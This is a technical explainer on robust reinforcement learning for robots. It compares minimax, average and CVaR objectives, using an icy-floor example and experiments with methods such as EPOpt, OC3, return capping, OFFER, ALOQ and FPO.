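The penalty depends on a threshold λ. Lanier and colleagues call a setting feasible if some policy can achieve an expected return of at least λ there. The best possible return is 30 on ice and −600 on the floor with no traction. With λ = 0, the floor with no traction is infeasible but ice is feasible, and minimax over the feasible floors selects slow. With λ = 50, ice is also infeasible, and minimax selects medium, which scores −20 on ice. Choosing λ therefore amounts to choosing how wide the uncertainty set should be.

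### Sets that are too narrow

A setting outside the uncertainty set has no influence on training, however dangerous it is. Even including a setting in the training range does not guarantee that the policy will handle it. The range that Tanabe and colleagues used for their pendulum included the lightest poles, and the policy from domain randomization still failed on them. This result contradicts the usual assumption behind domain randomization, stated in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), that a policy will be able to perform in the real environment if the training range covers the real parameters.

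The narrowest possible set contains only the nominal setting. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without any randomization or noise. In simulation without randomization, it survived 95 percent of runs on one test level, compared with 91 and 94 percent for two policies trained with randomization. The simulated survival rate did not predict what happened on the physical robot, where policies trained without randomization produced strong vibrations and fell immediately. The comparison removed both sensor noise and variation in physical parameters, so it does not show which mattered more.

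The experiment in *GzDRL* varied only physical parameters. Two policies learned to balance a pendulum on a simulated quadrotor, one with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 percent. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored 440 on average and the other scored 643. Scores varied widely between episodes, with spreads of 176 and 232, but over so many episodes that variation alone can't explain the 203-point gap. Differences between training runs could still explain part of it. The test measured only average performance under moderate changes, so it provides little evidence about rare dangerous settings.

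### Sets that are too wide

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that widening the set too far can make a policy cautious even on the nominal robot, reduce its precision, or make the task needlessly hard to learn. It recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical and randomizing only around what remains uncertain. The ranges should also respect dependencies between parameters. If heavier robots always come with stronger motors, for example, varying mass and motor strength separately adds unrealistic robots to the set that are heavy but have weak motors.

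The right width for an uncertainty set depends on how much data the designer has. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with shields, which block actions that could violate a safety requirement. With few samples, the uncertainty sets were wide, and the shields kept safety well above the required level but reduced reward. With more samples, the sets shrank and rewards approached those obtained with a shield based on a fully known model. Using only the best estimate of each probability to build the shield often led to high rewards, but with small or moderate samples, the shield frequently failed to meet the safety requirement.

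A very wide uncertainty set does not always make a policy cautious. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets that contain every distribution of next states within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of δ from the nominal one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a step has a 1 percent chance of a crash, an adversary can raise that chance to about 8 percent when δ = 0.1 and about 36 percent when δ = 1. Once δ reaches log 100, or about 4.6, the adversary can make the crash certain.

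If δ is at least log(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the adversary can force any possible next state. The problem then reduces to finding the worst path, however unlikely that path is.

In the earlier example of a robot halfway across a room, the nominal crash probability was 5 percent for going fast and 1 percent for going slowly. With δ above 4.6, both actions lead to a certain crash in the worst case, so their values are 0.9 × (−200) = −180 for fast and −20 − 180 = −200 for slow. The robust choice is now to go fast, because going slowly loses 20 points and appears to prevent nothing.

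Comparing worst-case scores across parameter ranges of different widths can mislead. When Tanabe and colleagues lowered the upper friction limit on their hopper task, the minimax policy's score rose, but the test also became easier because it excluded the highest friction values. A fair comparison would test both policies on the same range.

The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) states that large sets can lead to over-conservative policies and small ones to risky policies. It proposes a set that is wider for parameters that strongly affect the value of a state and narrower for the others. This gives the policy more protection against the most harmful errors, provided that the value estimates are accurate for unusual parameters.

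### When a low weight is the right weight

If the probabilities and returns are correct, an average gives ice the right weight. Over 1,000 crossings, fast earns an expected 90,400 points and medium 83,500. Fast's total already includes the 5,000 points lost on about ten icy days. An operator who has a fleet of cheap robots and can pay for the repairs would give up 6,900 points by choosing medium and gain nothing in return.

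Hiraoka and colleagues argue that designers often have prior knowledge of the parameters and should use it to weight the possible values. In their experiments on simulated robots, a method that limited the average loss in the worst tenth of cases performed better on average than minimax training. This comparison probably overstates how much minimax training lowers average performance, because the minimax baseline allowed the worst parameters to change at every step.

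The defence fails if the estimated probability of ice is wrong. Suppose ice occurs on 3 percent of days, which makes medium the better choice on average. About 19 percent of 100-day records would still contain at most one icy day, and a designer who trusted such a record would choose fast. A small error in a setting's probability matters more when the setting is more harmful.

The average objective also fails if the return leaves out some of the harm. Suppose a crash on ice destroys the only robot, which was meant to make 1,000 crossings. The fast robot then lasts about 100 crossings on average and earns about 9,040 points in total, while the medium robot earns 83,500. The average objective correctly ranks the medium robot higher, but only if the return covers the robot's whole working life instead of a single crossing.

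### When rarity does not matter

Minimax, by contrast, does not depend on how often a setting occurs, so the designer does not need to estimate the rate. Slow scores 30 on ice whether ice occurs on one day in three or one day in a million. This is valuable for very rare settings, because it would take about three million random draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million floor even once. No realistic record would be long enough to estimate that floor's probability, but a designer can add the floor to the set by hand.

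Minimax training protects against rare dangerous settings only if the uncertainty set contains the real setting and the search finds the worst setting in the set, which local minima can prevent. The set must also exclude settings in which every policy fails, and a crash must produce a lower return than a minor slip.

Even when all these conditions hold, the operator loses 50.5 points per crossing by choosing slow instead of fast. That loss may be reasonable for a robot that works around people, where one crash is unacceptable. For the fleet of cheap robots, it adds up to 50,500 points over 1,000 crossings, to avoid losing about 5,000 points to icy-day crashes.

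## Training on the worst fraction of settings

In the icy-floor example, the average objective selects the fast policy because ice has only 1 percent of the weight, and the minimax objective selects the slow policy because ice has all of it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over only the worst fraction of settings, which gives ice a weight between these two. It selects the medium policy for a wide range of fractions. Its main drawbacks are that training on the worst tenth of cases discards most of the simulated data, and that a setting much rarer than the chosen fraction still receives little weight.

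### Value at risk and CVaR

If the settings are ranked from lowest to highest expected return under a given policy and their probabilities are added up in that order, the *value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the return at which the running total first reaches α. CVaR is the average return over the worst settings whose probabilities add up to exactly α. If the last setting's probability would push the total past α, only the part needed to reach α counts.

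For the fast robot, the worst 10 percent of days are the icy ones (1 percent) and the damp ones (9 percent), so

CVaR at 10 percent = [0.01 × (−500) + 0.09 × 60] / 0.1 = 4

The same calculation gives 70 for medium and 39 for slow. The choice changes from fast to medium to slow as α falls:

| α | Fast | Medium | Slow | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 39.9 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 39.8 | Medium |
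| 0.1 | 4 | 70 | 39 | Medium |
| 0.05 | −52 | 60 | 38 | Medium |
| 0.01 | −500 | −20 | 30 | Slow |

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average return. At α = 0.01, the tail contains only ice, so CVaR equals the worst-case return. The fast policy is best when α is above 0.54, and the slow policy is best when α is below 0.0225.

VaR at 5 percent is 60 for fast, 80 for medium and 40 for slow, so it also selects medium. But the VaR for fast would still be 60 if the penalty for crashing on ice were 500,000 points instead of 500, because VaR depends only on the return at the edge of the tail.

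### Why ice can count for at most a tenth

CVaR is also the result of a game against an adversary that chooses probabilities. Suppose the adversary may replace the designer's probabilities p(w) with any others, q(w), as long as no setting becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. To lower the average return as far as possible, it gives the worst setting all the weight the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. By then it has used settings with a total original probability of α and multiplied each one's probability by 1/α. The resulting average is the CVaR:

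CVaR = min over q of Σ q(w) · J(π, w), where q(w) ≤ p(w)/α and the q(w) add up to 1

This is the *dual form*. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of ice from 0.01 to at most 0.1 and that of damp from 0.09 to at most 0.9. For the fast robot, the adversary raises both to these limits, and the average is 0.1 × (−500) + 0.9 × 60 = 4, as before.

The dual form shows how far CVaR protects against wrong probability estimates. A policy's true average return is at least its CVaR if no setting is more than 1/α times as common as the designer believes. The medium policy therefore averages at least 70 if ice occurs on no more than 10 percent of days and damp on no more than 90 percent.

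A wrong estimate can still lead to the wrong choice. If ice actually occurs on 5 percent of days, with correspondingly fewer dry days, the correct CVaR at 10 percent is 30 for medium and 35 for slow. But a designer who believes ice occurs on 1 percent of days would still choose medium. A setting with an estimated probability of zero has no weight at any α, because zero times 1/α is zero.

### EPOpt step by step

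Rajeswaran and colleagues applied CVaR to simulated robots in 2016 with their algorithm EPOpt, in which the fraction α has the name ε. Rajeswaran and colleagues repeat these steps in each round of training:

1. Draw N settings from the designer's distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each setting.
3. Find the return Q that marks the lowest fraction ε of the N returns.
4. Keep the episodes with returns of Q or less, and discard the others.
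5. Update the policy once with the remaining episodes, using an ordinary policy gradient method.

Rajeswaran and colleagues set N to 240, so with ε = 0.1 each update used about 24 episodes. Learning was unstable when they used small values of ε from the start. Updates on bad episodes mostly discourage actions, so a hopper that has not yet learned to hop may fail to find good ones. In the experiments that compared values of ε, they therefore trained with ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds and with the chosen value for the next 100.

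The update in step 5 approximates the gradient of CVaR. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, credit this gradient to Tamar and coauthors (2015) and give the following estimate, where q is the estimated VaR and Rᵢ is the return of episode i:

gradient ≈ 1/(αN) × Σ over tail episodes of (Rᵢ − q) × Σ over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)

∇ log π is the change in the policy's weights that makes the chosen action more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive in the tail, the update makes the actions in tail episodes less likely, with a larger effect for episodes further below the threshold.

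Subtracting q is essential because it changes the average direction of the gradient when training uses only the tail episodes, since a new policy also changes which episodes fall below the threshold. In ordinary training, subtracting a constant from every return only reduces noise. According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, Tamar and coauthors showed that the tail estimate is biased without such a baseline. EPOpt's performance dropped quickly when the researchers removed the baseline. They fitted it to the tail episodes' returns, which puts it near the middle of the tail instead of at its edge, so EPOpt optimizes CVaR only approximately.

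### The hopper tests

In the first test, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew the hopper's torso mass from a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The EPOpt policy lost almost no performance at any of the tested masses. The comparison policies were each trained on a single mass, so this test shows that varying the mass helps, but not whether focusing on the worst-performing fraction also helps.

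In the second test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia together, and tested the policies on a grid of parameter values. They also compared different values of ε, which separates the two effects. The last row shows a policy trained only on the mean parameters.

| ε | Average return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
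| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |
| Single setting | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |

Most of the improvement in the average return came from varying the parameters at all. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 more than doubled the 10th-percentile return and reduced the average by only 5 percent. A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the hopper fell in at least a quarter of the tests with ε = 1, but in only 5 to 10 percent with ε = 0.1.

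The improvement is much smaller further into the tail. The 5th percentile rose from 1,198 to 1,618, a score that still means falling over. Halving ε again to 0.05 raised it by only another 44 points and lowered the average by 174. The trend is not entirely smooth. The 5th percentile is lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case, but returns in settings with a probability of 1 percent could fall to any level without changing that percentile. Their training distribution also excluded the rarest values of mass, those below 3 or above 9. These limits are two standard deviations from the mean, so they remove about 4.6 percent of a normal distribution.

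The EPOpt policy did work under some variation it had not trained on. In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had also varied during training.

### Bad settings and bad luck

EPOpt's objective ranks settings by their expected return, but its algorithm ranks single episodes, which can go badly by chance. An unlucky episode from an ordinary setting can therefore take the place of an episode from a dangerous setting in the worst fraction.

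Suppose a policy always scores −20 on ice and 80 on damp floors. On dry floors it averages 85, but it scores −30 in the 15 percent of episodes where a wheel slips badly. A batch of 240 episodes includes about two on ice and 32 with a bad slip on a dry floor. The lowest tenth of the returns will usually come entirely from dry floors, so the policy learns nothing about ice in that update. Ranking by expected return would rank ice as the worst setting, but it requires several episodes in each setting, and ten per setting would take ten times as much simulation.

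An operator may prefer to rank episodes rather than settings, because a crash does the same damage whether ice or bad luck caused it. Ranking episodes trains the policy to avoid both kinds of crash. The choice mattered little for the finished hopper policies, because with ε = 0.1 the 10th percentile of returns in a given setting was close to the expected return. It matters more for a robot with noisy sensors or irregular ground.

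### Improving the average with a limit on the tail

Maximizing CVaR alone ignores returns outside the tail, so two policies with the same CVaR tie even if one does much better in the remaining settings. Hiraoka and colleagues (2019) instead maximize the average return and require CVaR to stay above a minimum. In the floor example with α = 0.1, a minimum of 0 allows both fast and medium, and fast has the higher average return. A minimum of 50 allows only medium, and no policy meets a minimum of 75.

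Their algorithm, OC3, adjusts three quantities during training:

- The policy. Every episode contributes its return, and those below a threshold v also incur a penalty proportional to the shortfall.
- The threshold v. It falls if more than the chosen fraction of episodes score below it, and rises if fewer do, so it tracks the VaR.
- The strength of the penalty. It grows while CVaR is below the required minimum and shrinks otherwise.

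The policy also tracks its accumulated reward relative to the threshold. This lets the algorithm apply the penalty at the end of the episode, when the total return is known. The method trains *options*, which are sub-policies that a robot follows for several steps before choosing again, but it also works for an ordinary policy.

Hiraoka and colleagues compared OC3 with three other ways to train options: maximizing the average, training for the worst parameters, and a version of EPOpt with ε = 0.1. They trained each method 36 times on each of six tasks, which combined three simulated robots with two kinds of parameter distribution, one continuous and one limited to two values per parameter. They required OC3 to match the best CVaR that any other method had reached on the same task, and it did so in 213 of 216 training runs. On average return, OC3 beat the worst-case method, as noted earlier,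 and also beat the EPOpt version on every task.

OC3 did at least as well as EPOpt on CVaR, which is surprising because EPOpt optimizes CVaR directly, while OC3 treats it only as a constraint. A likely reason is that OC3 learns from every episode, while EPOpt discards nine out of ten. OC3 also had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods' results showed what minimum was attainable, which a designer would not normally know.

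In one task, a hopper had to get past a box on ground whose friction was 2.0 in 90 percent of episodes and 0.1 in the rest. The hopper trained for average performance leaned far forward, which helped it jump over the box on normal ground but made it slip and fall on slippery ground. The OC3 hopper kept its torso upright. On normal ground it hopped onto the box and slid across, and on slippery ground it stopped in front of the box and stayed on its feet. However, the slippery setting had the same 10 percent probability as the tail, so it could fill the whole tail. Ice with a probability of 1 percent would make up at most a tenth of it.

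Like SR-AC's derivation, OC3's assumes that the parameters in each state are independent, which lets it use averaged dynamics. Averaging can almost completely hide the tail of bad outcomes. In the earlier slip example, crossings with three slips would make up 73 percent of the worst 1 percent of crossings if the floor stayed the same all day, but less than 0.01 percent with averaged dynamics. Hiraoka and colleagues also describe a way to draw one setting for each episode, which avoids this problem.

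### Percentile criteria and the mean-CVaR blend

The *percentile criterion* is an older way to account for uncertain models. It selects the policy with the highest return that the designer can expect to reach in, say, 95 percent of the possible models, which is the same as maximizing the VaR at 5 percent. Lobo and colleagues describe it as the most common robust objective for problems where the designer has a fixed batch of data and cannot experiment.

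Minimax over a set that contains 95 percent of the probability is a cautious way to approximate the percentile criterion, because a policy's worst return over that set can be no higher than its VaR at 5 percent. But Lobo and colleagues note that when many probabilities are uncertain, statistical confidence regions are often so large that the policies become overly cautious.

They also object to the criterion itself. It ignores the average, so it would rate the medium policy no higher than one that scores 80 on every floor. It ignores how bad the returns below the percentile are. And it is not convex, which makes it hard to optimize. Their alternative blends the average with CVaR:

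score = (1 − λ) × average return + λ × CVaR

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and both terms use the expected return in each model, so randomness within an episode does not affect the ranking. With α = 0.1, the choice in the floor example changes from fast to medium once λ exceeds about 0.095. The dual form of the blend also sets a lower limit on each weight. With λ = 0.5, the adversary can give ice a weight between 0.005 and 0.055 and must give dry floors a weight of at least 0.45.

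Finding the best policy for this score is NP-hard, even when λ = 0 and the score is the plain average. The best stationary policy may need to randomize, and a policy that remembers past events can score higher than any stationary one.

Lobo and colleagues propose two algorithms. SR-MILP finds the best deterministic stationary policy by solving all the sampled models together. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, and each variable must have the same value in every model. SR-MILP works only for small problems, while SRVI handles larger ones by approximation. SRVI lets the adversary choose the weights on the models separately in each state, which makes the problem rectangular, and then uses value iteration with a simplified value function.

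The error bound for the approximation behind SRVI has two parts. One grows as the models differ more in how they distribute the robot's time among states. The other is zero if the same models are worst in every state. Ice might be worst everywhere on a simple floor, but in the earlier example of the crate and the ramp, high grip was worst at one and low grip at the other.

Lobo and colleagues first tested the algorithms on a pest control problem with 51 levels of pest population and five possible treatments. They estimated 100 possible models from 300 observed transitions and looked at the worst 30 percent. The policy for the averaged model had the highest average profit but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. A method based on the percentile criterion reduced this risk but lowered average profit and did not account for the most extreme losses. Both new algorithms achieved better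 combinations of average and tail performance than the earlier methods.

The second test simulated monthly chemotherapy decisions. Lobo et al. trained on 100 sampled models and tested on 50 others. With a suitable λ, SRVI beat versions of the robust and soft-robust methods of Mankowitz et al. and Derman et al. on both average and tail performance. A higher λ improved the tail on the training models, as expected, but did not do so consistently on the test models. The tail estimate for the test models is unreliable because the worst tenth of 50 models is only five.

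### What the gradient leaves out

With α = 0.05, the CVaR gradient discards 95 percent of the episodes, so its estimate of how to change the policy is noisier. If individual episodes are equally variable, using 24 of 240 makes the standard error about three times as large as using all of them, and using two or three makes it about ten times as large.

The discarded episodes are also the most successful ones. Early in training, some of them went well because the policy happened to try a better action, and the update cannot reinforce that action. Mead and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success", a term from earlier work by Greenberg and coauthors.

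If every tail episode has the same return, Rᵢ − q is zero for all of them, so the gradient is zero and the policy does not change. This can happen when the reward takes only a few values. For example, if a crash ends the crossing with a return of 0 and at least a tenth of crossings end this way, the CVaR gradient at 10 percent is zero, even though the policy has the most to learn at this point.

Training on the ordinary average first and lowering α later helps with both problems, as it did for EPOpt. Mead and colleagues warn that the policy may then stay near the solution that is best on average. For example, a robot that has learned a short but dangerous route may never try the longer, safe one.

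### Learning from every episode

Mead and colleagues propose return capping, which keeps all episodes but replaces any return above a cap C with C, so a policy gets no extra credit for exceeding the cap. They prove that maximizing the average capped return gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if C equals the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy.

In the floor example with α = 0.1, the right cap is 80, the VaR of the medium policy. The average capped returns are then:

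- Fast: 0.90 × 80 + 0.09 × 60 − 0.01 × 500 = 72.4
- Medium: 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 20 = 79.0
- Slow: 39.9

Medium is the best choice, as it is under CVaR. In this example, any cap between about 41 and 92 gives the same result, while a higher cap selects fast and a lower one selects slow.

The designer doesn't know the right cap C in advance, so the algorithm moves C gradually toward the current policy's VaR and never lets C fall below a minimum. The algorithm also adjusts the reward at each step so that the rewards add up to the capped return, which makes it easier to tell which actions helped.

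Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the plain CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, a stronger version of that gradient method. In a maze with a short route past a guard and a longer, safe route, return capping found the safe route in all six training runs with α = 0.05. CVaR-PPO found it in two runs, took the risky route in one and did not reach the goal in the other three. The plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal. In a driving task, return capping and CVaR-PPO performed similarly, except that two of CVaR-PPO's eight runs never learned to reach the destination.

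The results depended on the minimum cap. In the maze, setting it to the theoretically correct value made the policy settle on the risky route, while a lower minimum let it explore longer routes. In a lunar landing task, return capping worked consistently only when the minimum came from a policy already trained to maximize average return, and training that policy took another 400,000 simulation steps. The randomness in these tasks came from rewards, road costs and noisy movement, not from physical parameters that stay fixed for an episode. The results are therefore evidence that return capping makes the gradient more efficient, but they don't show how well it prepares a robot for different physical conditions, such as ice.

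*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes other ways to use more of the data. One is to predict how likely an episode is to fall in the tail and weight its rewards accordingly. Another is to mix a policy trained for the average with a more cautious one, which works mainly when both would take the same action in most states. In Mead and colleagues' landing task, where the two policies would land in different places, the mixture behaved like the policy trained for the average.

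Luo and Delage's method uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. They add a second term, made up of these VaRs, to the objective. This term does not change the objective's value, but the algorithm can learn it from every transition, including those in good episodes. For each state and each level β, the algorithm stores an estimate of the VaR of the future return. In the simplest version, an outcome above the estimate raises it by a small amount proportional to β, and an outcome below lowers it by a small amount proportional to 1 − β. The estimate settles where a fraction β of the outcomes fall below it.

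Luo and Delage report that their method substantially improves on the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperforms other existing methods in tasks where they could verify risk-averse behaviour. However, the method assumes an ordinary MDP, and a hidden friction coefficient violates that assumption, so a designer would need to adapt it somewhat before relying on it for uncertain parameters.

### Choosing α

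The designer can use the dual form to choose α. If the designer thinks the estimated probabilities could be too low by a factor of three, α should be about one third. With this α, the CVaR in the floor example is 71.2 for fast, 80.5 for medium and 39.7 for slow, so the designer would choose medium.

If the designer is worried about one particular setting, α should not be much larger than that setting's probability. At α = 0.1, a setting with a probability of 0.001 makes up at most a hundredth of the tail.

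A small α makes CVaR more sensitive to settings in which every policy fails. At α = 0.1, the one-in-a-million floor with no traction has a weight of at most 0.00001, too little to affect the choice of policy. But if such settings made up a tenth of the distribution, they could fill the tail, and training would learn nothing useful from it. The designer would then have to remove them from the distribution or choose a larger α.

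The amount of simulation required also limits how small α can be. To keep 24 tail episodes per update, as EPOpt does, a designer needs 240 episodes at α = 0.1, 2,400 at α = 0.01 and 24,000 at α = 0.001. At α = 0.001, 200 updates would require 4.8 million episodes. Greenberg and coauthors reduce the number of episodes needed by drawing high-risk conditions more often than they occur, which is possible only if the designer controls at least part of the simulator's randomness.

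## Sampling dangerous settings more often than they occur

A designer who controls the simulator can put the robot on ice as often as they like. If training gives each icy episode less weight, in proportion to how much the simulator oversamples ice, it still maximizes the average return over real floors but has more data about ice. If training weights every episode equally, it maximizes the average return over floors that are icier than the real ones, which can lead to a different policy.

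### Importance weights

Suppose the simulator draws ice in 30 percent of episodes and splits the other 70 percent between dry and damp floors in their usual ratio. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each episode's contribution by a weight:

weight = p(w) / q(w)

Here p(w) is the real probability of the setting, and q(w), called the proposal distribution, is the probability that the simulator draws it. An icy episode has a weight of 0.01/0.30 = 1/30, and every other episode has a weight of 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41. For the fast policy, ice therefore contributes 0.30 × (1/30) × (−500) = −5 to the weighted average, the same as when 1 percent of episodes are icy. Dry and damp floors still contribute 90 and 5.4, so the average is still 90.4.

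A batch of 100 ordinary episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no ice. If ice is sampled 30 percent of the time, that chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Sampling ice more often makes it easier to compare policies. Suppose the designer runs both fast and medium on every floor the simulator draws and averages the difference in return. The true difference is 6.9 points in favour of fast. With 100 ordinary draws, the standard error of the estimate is 5.0 points. With 100 draws at 30 percent ice and the correct weights, it is 1.9 points. Ordinary sampling would need about 680 draws to match that.

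Oversampling ice makes some estimates less precise. The standard error of fast's own average rises from 6.0 to 7.1 points, because dry and damp floors supply most of that average and now make up only 70 percent of the batch. The best proposal draws each setting in proportion to its probability times the size of the quantity the designer wants to average. For the difference between fast and medium, it draws ice about 24 percent of the time.

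A poorly chosen proposal can make the estimate noisier than ordinary sampling does. If the designer mistakenly draws ice in only 0.1 percent of episodes, each icy episode has a weight of 10. About nine batches in ten contain no ice, and one icy episode in a batch lowers the estimated lead of fast by 48 points. The standard error is 15.2 points, three times that of ordinary sampling.

Weights also become extreme if the simulator redraws parameters during an episode, because the weight is then the product of the ratios for every step. Suppose each metre of a 100-metre floor is wet with probability 0.1, and the simulator doubles this to 0.2. A crossing with no wet patches then has a weight of 1.125¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted crossings give an estimate only about as precise as two or three ordinary ones. Static settings avoid this because each episode needs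 only one ratio.

### Leaving the weights out

With ice at 30 percent and no weights, the averages are −82.5 for fast, 53.2 for medium and 37.0 for slow, so training selects medium. The designer is still using the soft-robust objective, but with a different p(w). This may be sensible, since many designers would prefer medium anyway. But someone who raises the share of ice just to speed up learning may not notice that doing so changes the objective.

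Importance sampling gets ice into the sample, but with the correct weights, ice still counts for only 1 percent of the average. Training therefore still selects the fast policy, which crashes on ice.

The weights matter less when the policy can tell which setting it is in. Its best behaviour on ice then doesn't depend on how often ice occurs, so oversampling ice without weights doesn't change the best policy.

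### OFFER learns what to oversample

Frank, Mannor and Precup applied importance sampling to reinforcement learning in 2008, but their method required the designer to know in advance which rare events mattered. OFFER, short for off-environment reinforcement learning, learns the proposal during training. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, designed it for "significant rare events", which are events that seldom happen but substantially affect the average return. It repeats three steps:

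1. Draw the settings from the proposal and run an episode.
2. Update the policy with the gradient from that episode, multiplied by the importance weight.
3. Adjust the proposal to reduce the variance of the weighted gradient. If an episode produced a large weighted gradient, this makes similar episodes more likely.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a version of mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. In 1 percent of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. An ordinary policy gradient method improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress on the overall average. OFFER substantially improved the average, although it initially learned more slowly in normal episodes. It sampled the rare event about 80 percent of the time when the policy could observe the event, and about 90 percent when it couldn't. These rates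 are close to what the rule for the best proposal suggests. If gradients are proportional to penalties, the rare event has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 0.99 for normal episodes, so it should be sampled about 91 percent of the time.

The proof that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy requires that the proposal distribution can generate every possible episode. If it can, a poor proposal slows learning but does not change the result. The proof also assumes that training stays in a region around the optimum where the objective is well behaved, which may not hold for a neural network.

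OFFER needs the real probabilities and a simulator in which the designer can change those probabilities. If parameters change within an episode, it also needs the probability of each transition to calculate the weights. Similar settings do not have to produce similar returns, but the proposal distribution must change smoothly as the algorithm adjusts it.

### ALOQ predicts returns before simulating them

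Weights are unnecessary if a statistical model can predict the return in each setting. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, fit a Gaussian process to the returns observed so far. This model predicts the return of any policy in any setting, together with the uncertainty of the prediction. Their algorithm, ALOQ, works as follows:

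1. For each policy, average the predicted returns using the real probabilities p(w). Select the policy with the highest average plus a bonus for uncertainty.
2. For that policy, find the setting in which a simulation would reduce the uncertainty about its average the most, and run an episode there.
3. Run a second episode with the policy that currently looks best, choosing the setting in the same way.
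4. Add both results to the model and repeat.

Because the average in step 1 uses p(w), the choice of which settings to simulate does not change the objective.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. Too much torque could break a joint, depending on the friction, which was unknown. Paul and colleagues estimated the distribution of friction from trial runs and compared three policies on 1,000 friction values drawn from that distribution.

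| Method | Average cost | Episodes with a cost of 70 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 0.2% |
| ALOQ with randomly drawn settings | 25.95 | 5.5% |
| Best policy for the most likely friction | 28.76 | 4.2% |

ALOQ gave up a little performance in ordinary episodes. Its cost was below 20 in 61.3 percent of episodes, compared with 67.1 percent for the policy tuned to the most likely friction. In two related arm tasks, one with a wall that was occasionally close and one with a 5 percent chance of a joint breaking at some angles, standard policy gradient methods settled on poor policies even after 10,000 simulator calls. The same methods solved both tasks without these hazards, which shows that they could learn the basic movement.

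ALOQ also selected a gait for a six-legged robot. Each of four legs had a 10 percent chance of being short and a 5 percent chance of being missing, which gives 81 combinations of leg conditions. The chosen gait had a much higher expected reward than the one found with randomly drawn settings, and it worked on the physical robot when damage was limited to the rear legs. Each damaged combination was uncommon in the simulated test, although 48 percent of robots would have at least one damaged leg.

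ALOQ needs an estimate of p(w) and a simulator that can run any chosen setting. It also relies heavily on its Gaussian process's assumption that similar settings give similar returns. To handle sudden changes, such as those caused by hitting a wall, it stretches and compresses the parameter scales. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations, and it can search over only a few policy parameters. For the six-legged robot, ALOQ avoided the limit on policy parameters by choosing from an existing collection of gaits.

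### Fingerprint policy optimisation

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their method, FPO, uses a Gaussian process to choose how often to draw each setting, while a standard policy gradient algorithm trains the policy. A network has too many parameters for a Gaussian process, so the method summarizes each policy by a "fingerprint", such as the mean and spread of the states it visits. Each round has four steps:

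1. Given the current fingerprint, predict which sampling distribution will produce the best policy after one update.
2. Draw settings from that distribution and update the policy without importance weights.
3. Measure the new policy's average return, using the real probabilities.
4. Record the result to improve the next prediction.

The missing weights bias each update. But step 3 scores the resulting policy by its average over the real distribution, so the method favours a distorted sample only if it leads to a policy that does well on that distribution.

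The experiments used three tasks. A walker had to get close to a cliff edge whose position varied, and lost 5,000 points if it fell. A simulated cheetah normally had to run at speed 2, but in 2 percent of cases it could earn a large bonus by running at speed 4. An ant that moved faster than speed 2 had a 5 percent chance of damage, which carried a large penalty. The table shows the median final average return over ten training runs, and a dash means the method was not run.

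| Method | Cliff | Cheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPO | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| Ordinary sampling | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Randomly chosen sampling rates | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Every setting, with correct weights | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| EPOpt | 282 | 4,066 | −1,607 |
| OFFER | – | 1,097 | – |
| ALOQ | 57 | – | – |

OFFER succeeded on mountain car but did hardly better than ordinary sampling on the cheetah task. Low-variance gradients don't necessarily lead to good policies. Running every setting with the correct weights eliminates sampling error in how often each setting appears, but this method still did worse than FPO on both robots. The correct gradient gives the best small step from the current policy, but a series of such steps can end at a poor local optimum.

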